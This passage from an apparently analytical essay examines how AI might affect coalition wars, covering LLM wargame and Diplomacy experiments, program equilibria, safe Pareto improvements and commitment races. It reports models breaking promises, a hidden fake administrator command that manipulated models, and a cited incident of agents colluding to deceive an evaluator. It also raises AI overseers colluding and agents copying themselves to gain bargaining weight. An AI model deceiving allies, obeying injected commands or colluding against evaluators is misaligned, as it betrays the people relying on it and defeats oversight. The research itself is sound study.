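Much of the effect of a third player could come simply from having one more player who might attack. If each player independently had the same chance of attacking, adding a third would raise the share of games with an attack from 65% to about 79%. But the models' private reasoning also turned more towards pre-emption, which may explain some of the effect. Attacks were less common when players could send messages, which is more encouraging for coalitions that keep talking. However, the first attack ended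 the game, so the experiment cannot show whether messages would help players stop a war that had already begun.

### Promises and betrayal in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to a coalition war because players need allies and have to decide who gets the territory they capture. In 2022 the technology company Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate planning program and played the game at a human level. *AI Deception* (2023) found that Cicero broke agreements with its allies, although Meta had tried to train it to be honest. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) examined whether Cicero was as good at communicating as at winning. According to Duffy and colleagues' summary, the paper showed that Cicero won mainly through strategy.

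Duffy and colleagues then built a version of the game that ordinary language models could play without special training. They usually had the model under test play France, with a small model playing the other six powers. To study promises, they followed four models for eight games each. The models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average.

The models were better at keeping promises not to attack or interfere than promises to help. Three of the four models broke 60% to 62% of their promises to join an attack, and the fourth broke 78%. They broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units, depending on the model. A fighting coalition depends most on these two kinds of promises to help. Some of the failures may have been due to incompetence, since the models often issued invalid orders and had particular trouble with support moves.

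Duffy and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a wedge strategy. They set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win some of them over. Appeals to reason, empathy or fairness rarely worked. Lies worked 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command hidden in a message worked 31% of the time.

Success meant only that a player rated Turkey as less hostile after one round of talks, not that it stopped fighting, and all the targets were copies of the same small model. Still, the result suggests that if a government lets a language model handle its diplomatic messages, an enemy could try to manipulate the model instead of persuading the officials who use it.

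Most models rated the other players as more hostile as their own territory grew. This resembles the quarrels between victors that Wolford and his colleagues studied, but the scoring encouraged it. Players earned points for surviving, territory and winning alone, but none for a shared victory.

### Ending a war, differing aims and divided spoils

None of these studies has all three features that an experiment would need to show how AI might affect a coalition's decision to stop fighting: players can end the war by agreement, allies have different aims, and allies must divide the spoils.

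| Study | Players | Could they end a war by agreement? | Did allies have different aims? | Did allies have to divide spoils? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 2 | Yes, by conceding or surrendering | No allied players | No |
| Ricci | 2 | Yes, by accepting peace | No allied players | No |
| Chupilkin | 2 or 3 | No, the first attack ended the game | No allied players | No |
| Adl and Williams | 6 | No war to end | Yes | No, they disputed control of one island |
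| Duffy and colleagues | 7 | No general peace | Yes, each wanted to win | Yes, captured territory |

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 2,400 trials in which models chose partners according to their skills in mathematics, facts and logic. The trials test how coalitions form, but they include no enemy with whom the partners could make peace.

The Greenland games hint at how different aims might matter. The United States peacefully acquired the island in only 1.9% of the games that Adl and Williams counted, and only three of the eight models ever did so. The most successful, DeepSeek V3.2, worked entirely through Denmark rather than Greenland itself. The United States and North Vietnam similarly negotiated much of South Vietnam's future without Thieu, its president.

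A better experiment could use the payoffs of the running example. Models would play A, B and D and could agree on a general peace or a separate one, and fighting would reduce all three players' payoffs. Because the researchers would know the settlement range in advance, they could tell whether players who failed to agree had missed a possible deal or had none available. They could give some pairs of A and B the same forecast and other pairs conflicting forecasts, and see which pairs stopped fighting sooner.

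## Coalitions whose members are AI systems

Suppose that A, B and D are AI systems, each with its own goal and resources, and can fight and bargain without orders from a government. No known AI system is in that position, but some researchers expect that future ones might be. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists conflict, along with miscoordination and collusion, as one of three ways groups of AI systems could fail. It also counts commitment and trust among seven risk factors.

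War values and settlement ranges would work as they do for states, but AI systems might have better ways to make promises believable. They could show each other the code that controls their actions. Each could also commit in code to act in a stated way only if the other's code meets some test. They could divide future gains through an unbreakable contract, or merge into one agent with a joint goal.

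States can do a little of this through legislation, although a parliament can repeal a bill it has passed. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) suggests that countries in climate talks might pass bills that bind them only if other countries' bills contain certain terms.

### Pledges written in code

In the earlier example of a separate peace, A could get 30 in a general peace or 33 by leaving the coalition, which left B with 12.1. Suppose that if both partners approach D separately, D plays them off against each other and each gets 20.

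| | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A stays | A 30, B 30 | A 12.1, B 33 |
| A leaves | A 33, B 12.1 | A 20, B 20 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A does better by leaving whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore leave and end with 20 each, although each would have had 30 if both had stayed.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way for players that act through computer programs to cooperate. Each player submits a program that receives the other's code before it chooses an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest such program, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

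If A and B both submit CliqueBot, both stay in the coalition. If A submits a program that leaves, B's program leaves too, and A gets 20 instead of 30. Neither partner can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. A pledge between states needs a later penalty, such as a cut in loans, but here each partner's program already contains its response to the other's program.

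CliqueBot works only if the partners' programs match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one agent is written in C++ and the other in Python, they will defect against each other. AI systems from different developers would have this problem even if both wanted to cooperate.

A more flexible program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none within a set length. It never stays while its partner leaves. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if a proof of it existed, then the system can also prove the statement itself.

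Programs can also simulate each other. One design cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. The small probability keeps the two from simulating each other forever. With three players, however, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the simulations multiply (*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024). A coalition war has at least three parties, so the coalition's members would need some way to stop all the simulations together.

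Readable code does not guarantee that the coalition will hold. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any pure equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium when players submit programs, so A and B could both submit programs that always leave. D could use the same methods. Earlier, A preferred a separate peace to a general one only if it was at least 91% sure that D would keep its word. If D can bind itself in code, A no longer has that doubt, and D's wedge strategy becomes more effective.

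What the partners can observe about each other also matters. Duclaux and colleagues consider programs with only partial information about their opponents. They find that if both players can change what they do without changing what the other observes, the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. If B can examine A only by testing it, and A can tell a test from a real offer by D, then A can pass every test and still leave. B should therefore trust A's code no more than it would trust an ordinary promise.

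### Showing a secret only to those who will not exploit it

Private information can also prevent peace. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that offers to split a territory with a rival without knowing how strong the rival's army is. The rival could let inspectors verify its strength, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could then attack. If the first country thinks its rival is probably weak, a strong rival ends up fighting instead of letting inspectors in.

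D can face the same choice in the running example. Suppose again that A and B put their chance of victory at 0.9 when it is really 0.6, which rules out any settlement. D could make peace possible by proving its strength through an inspection. But if the inspection would reveal a weak point, and D would lose 25 from an attack on it, D will refuse, because it can gain at most 20 from peace.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that discloses a secret only to programs that will disclose their own and then carry out an agreed plan. D's program would reveal D's strength to A and B only if their code ruled out attacking the weak point. If one party submitted a different program, the other parties' programs would withhold their information from that party and punish it. The programs can treat each recipient differently, so A and B could also share secrets with each other that they kept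 from D.

With ideal versions of these programs, the parties can reach any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each party at least what it could get while the others punished it. Earlier work had to exclude outcomes that gave a party a reason to lie about its strength. That exclusion is unnecessary here because the parties verify what others disclose.

The version that DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote as an algorithm can be exploited slightly, because it sometimes cooperates unconditionally to avoid an endless loop. They show that a player can gain at most *u*((1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1) by cheating, where *u* is the highest payoff any player can get and *ε* is the small probability used to stop the loop. In the running example, where *u* is 100 and *ε* is 1%, the limit is about 2. A shared random signal solves the hydra problem by making the programs stop simulating each other at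 the same point.

A party must also prove that the code it shows is the code it runs, without letting others read its secrets from that code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for strategy from the code that holds private information. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed computing environment, where the copies would inspect each other and report only what everyone had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the system would delete the environment's contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current institution or AI system has the transparency and commitment abilities their method needs.

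### A contract with the rising partner

An enforceable contract would solve the earlier problem of the rising partner, in which the war values were 43 for A, 7 for B and 30 for D. In that case, A refused peace because it could not hold B to a promise of a larger share.

If code enforces the division, A can accept 45, with 15 for B and 40 for D. Many other divisions would also work, and the contract does not determine which one the partners choose. One common rule gives each party its war value plus an equal share of the 20 that peace saves. The result depends on how many parties bargain.

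| | A | B | A and B together | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War value | 43 | 7 | 50 | 30 |
| All three bargain separately | 49.7 | 13.7 | 63.3 | 36.7 |
| A and B merge and bargain as one | 48 | 12 | 60 | 40 |

When the three bargain separately, A and B together receive two of the three shares of the savings. After merging, they receive one of two, so they lose about 3.3 by uniting, and D gains that amount.

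Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox, or the Harsanyi paradox after the game theorist John Harsanyi. Chae and Heidhues derive it in a model that treats a coalition as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members. They find that forming a coalition does not help its members in "pure" bargaining, where nobody gets any of the benefits unless everyone agrees.

The result in the table rests on four assumptions, each of which could be wrong: every bargainer gets the same share of the savings, every bargainer must consent, a merged agent counts as one, and merging leaves the war values unchanged. In *The Harsanyi paradox and the 'right to talk' in bargaining among coalitions*, Vidal-Puga lets coalition members keep their own chances to make proposals, and the paradox disappears in the example he studies. If the merged agent here kept two of the three shares, it would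 get 63.3.

Chae and Heidhues also find that forming a coalition can benefit its members when bargaining is not pure. Their separate paper, *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, shows that two players on the same side of independent negotiations can gain bargaining power by joining together. Its main example is cable operators that negotiate with broadcasters in two separate markets. Partners in a coalition war are in a different position because they bargain over the same stake.

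A merged agent might also fight better. If its chance of victory rose from 0.6 to more than about 0.633 and its costs stayed the same, it would recover what it lost by bargaining as one party instead of two.

Protection against a separate peace may be the best reason to merge. When the partners were equally strong and A made a separate peace for 33, the other two got 45.1 between them. They would get 63.3 by bargaining separately over a general peace, and 60 as a merged agent. Merging therefore benefits the pair if the chance of such an exit without a merger is above about 18%.

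### What a merged agent would want

If A and B merge into one agent, the rising partner, A, loses its reason to wait, because it will no longer exist separately to claim a larger share later. But A and B must first agree on what the new agent should want, and B will ask for more if it knows how much A values an early peace.

A merged agent that maximises a weighted sum of the partners' goals may give everything to one of them. Suppose it counts each unit for A as worth 0.6 and each unit for B as worth 0.4. If it can divide the 60 units freely, it will give them all to A, because each unit counts for more there. The partners could instead write fixed shares into the agent, or tell it to maximise the product of their gains over their war values, which would give A 48 and B 12. They would still be bargaining over the spoils when they chose a rule, because the rule determines how much each gets.

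The joint goal would be easier to write if the partners wanted different things. In the two-province example, A cared only about X and B only about Y, so an agent that won both could satisfy both partners. If it could win only one, the choice would again depend on the weights.

### Agreeing on something better than war

Partners with perfect contracts may still disagree about what would happen without a contract. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with the game Chicken, in which each of two players wants to dare while the other swerves. If both expect to win, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who gives way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) observes that even the decision to replace the game with a sure $5 each depends on how people would have played it.

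In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider players who send representatives to act for them. They ask whether the players can change the representatives' instructions so that nobody ends up worse off, however the representatives would otherwise have played. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

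The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a simulated war as an example. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they honour the result of the simulation instead of fighting. In the case of the rising partner, A could expect 48 from this, B 12 and D 40. Each saves what it would have lost by fighting.

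A simulated war can help even when the parties disagree about who would win. Suppose again that A and B put their chance of winning at 0.9, D puts it at 0.6, and the partners would share equally. No fixed division satisfies all three, but A and B each expect 45 from the simulation instead of 40 from a real war, and D expects 40 instead of 30. The three need to agree only that the simulation is a faithful copy of the war, but enforcement is still needed to prevent the loser from starting a real war afterwards.

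Sauerberg and Oesterheld achieve something similar without a simulation. Players first choose between symbolic moves, and a binding agreement then turns those moves into real actions and payments. In one example, the agreement changes a game of Chicken as follows.

| | Both dare | One dares, the other swerves | Both swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | −9 each | 5 and 1 | 3 each |
| Game under the agreement | −2 each | 5 and 3 | 4 each |

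If both choose to dare, they collide only five times in twelve and both swerve the rest of the time. If only the first player dares, the second makes a large concession worth 8 to the first, and the first gives 3 back. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, but no outcome is worse for either player.

In randomly generated games, payments made such improvements possible much more often than earlier methods did. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also prove that improvements exist in nearly every game where players aren't dividing a fixed total, if the players can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the symbolic result. But random games may not resemble wars, and an outsider that traded with three warring AI systems would have to trust their code too.

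DiGiovanni and colleagues let programs renegotiate after their demands clash. Each program keeps its original demand, but if the demands would lead to an inefficient outcome, the programs check whether they both propose the same improvement and adopt it if they do. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Their programs could agree to compete for control without the device, which would make the conflict less destructive.

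DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player prefers a program that is willing to renegotiate, given certain assumptions about what players believe, mainly that others will not punish this willingness. They also find that optimal play guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome.

In their example, two assistants must schedule a meeting. One time is worth 3 to the first assistant and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. Failing to meet is worth nothing, so the guarantee gives each assistant 1. The guarantee is useless in the running example because an efficient division could leave a party with nothing, and war is worth more than nothing to all three parties. It would matter if war were so destructive that a party would do better to give in completely than to fight.

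Making conflict less destructive can also encourage tougher bargaining. If A no longer fears the damage of a war, it may demand more, and B may then refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that each party should demand only what it would have demanded if its counterpart had not joined the scheme. Checking this requires knowing what A would have demanded if B had not joined, which is possible in a mathematical model of programs whose code can be read but may be very hard in practice.

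The parties may also prefer different improvements. D would rather have the simulated war, which gives it 40, while A and B would rather divide the savings equally among the three, which leaves D with 36.7. Both options are better than fighting, and each side can argue that its own choice is fair. A safe improvement avoids having to agree on a fair division only if the parties can agree on which safe improvement to use.

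### Committing too soon

An agent that can bind itself has a reason to do so before others do. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that agents which care only about consequences may rush into commitments that end in disaster. In the example with war values of 43, 7 and 30, suppose A irrevocably demands 55. The others need only 37, so peace is still possible. Peace is also possible if B alone demands 20. But if each makes its demand before learning of the other's, the three minimums add up to 105 and the war continues.

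The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar case in which two systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. If A adds an escape clause, promising to withdraw its demand whenever it clashes with another, B can exploit the clause by demanding more. Each system may therefore prefer a commitment without an escape clause.

Readable code does not prevent this either. In the scheduling example, both players may submit a program that insists on their favourite time because each expects the other to yield, in which case the meeting doesn't take place. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that superintelligent systems could avoid commitment races. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap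 between commitments from becoming a disaster. The overlap of 5 in the example would be such a case.

A joint commitment made early can also outlast its usefulness. Suppose A and B program themselves to accept nothing unless D gives up at least 63. This prevents D from buying off either partner, and D will accept those terms as long as the coalition's chance of winning is 0.6. If the chance falls to 0.5, D will give up no more than 60. The code then rules out every settlement D would accept, although peace would still save 20. The Allies took a similar risk when they demanded unconditional surrender, but they could make exceptions.

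The partners could lower their minimum as their chance of victory falls. They would then have to agree on how to measure that chance, and D would have a reason to distort the measurement.

### Unverifiable goals and multiplying copies

The models with readable programs assume that a program's code reveals what it will do. AI systems based on neural networks are much harder to read, because their behaviour depends on a huge number of learned parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers planned for it.

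Even if A showed B an honest program, B would still have to check that no other copy of A, running elsewhere, controlled part of A's army. If A and B merged into one agent, B would similarly have to confirm that the agent had the joint goal. Otherwise, merging might amount to surrendering to A.

A surrogate goal might be easier to check. An agent would give its successor a new goal for opponents to threaten instead of what the agent really cares about. D could then threaten the new goal, which would be harmless, and A's successor would concede just as often as it would have under a real threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that others might only need to verify this change in the successor's goals. But D must believe the successor cares about the new goal, or D will return to real threats.

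*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers safe improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. Verifying a commitment afterwards is less demanding than reading another agent's intentions in advance. In a coalition war, such commitments would help most if the partners could still punish a breach, and least if the betrayal had already destroyed one of them.

A different problem is that an AI system might increase its bargaining weight by copying itself. If D split into eight agents and all ten bargainers shared the savings equally, each would receive 2. D's copies would then have 46 in total, up from 36.7, leaving A with 45 and B with 9. A and B could respond by copying themselves.

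Such a rule should count only copies that could independently refuse a settlement, but D could program every copy to be able to refuse. The parties could instead base bargaining weight on resources or military strength. D would then gain nothing by dividing itself, but the three would have to agree on how to measure strength, which is often what they are fighting about.

### Whether such agents will ever exist

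AI systems may never own resources or have stable goals of their own, in which case the governments and companies that control them will remain the real members of the coalition. Systems that do become independent may have good reason to hide how they work. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing a model's strategy or source code may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may not work together.

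Other researchers are looking for less demanding versions of program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret other agents' code approximately, so an agent can respond to what the code seems to mean without a formal proof.

An approximate reader could be enough in some cases. In the table of staying and leaving, suppose B's reader always recognises a loyal partner, and B leaves if the reader detects that A plans to leave. A would get 20 if caught and 33 if not, compared with 30 for staying. A therefore does better by staying if the reader catches more than about 23% of disloyal programs. But A could look for code that this reader tends to miss, so a high average detection rate would not make the pledge safe.

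Current systems provide little evidence about agreements of this kind. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports from informal experience that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe improvements. It expects advanced AI systems would probably use them anyway, but worries that hasty commitments by earlier systems or by people could make this impossible. It plans to test whether models recommend such commitments.

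Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together to deceive an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. This suggests that AI agents can cooperate even when it puts them at a disadvantage. But these agents shared a goal and had no spoils to divide, so the incident is weak evidence about partners with different aims.

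The incident also shows why people might not want AI systems to reach agreements too easily. Some safety methods depend on one AI system checking another, and the two could agree to protect each other instead. Duclaux and colleagues found in computer experiments with simple programs that greater transparency increased cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They therefore suggest that designers may need to control how much AI agents can learn about each other, although the same restriction would make it harder for warring agents to trust a peace.
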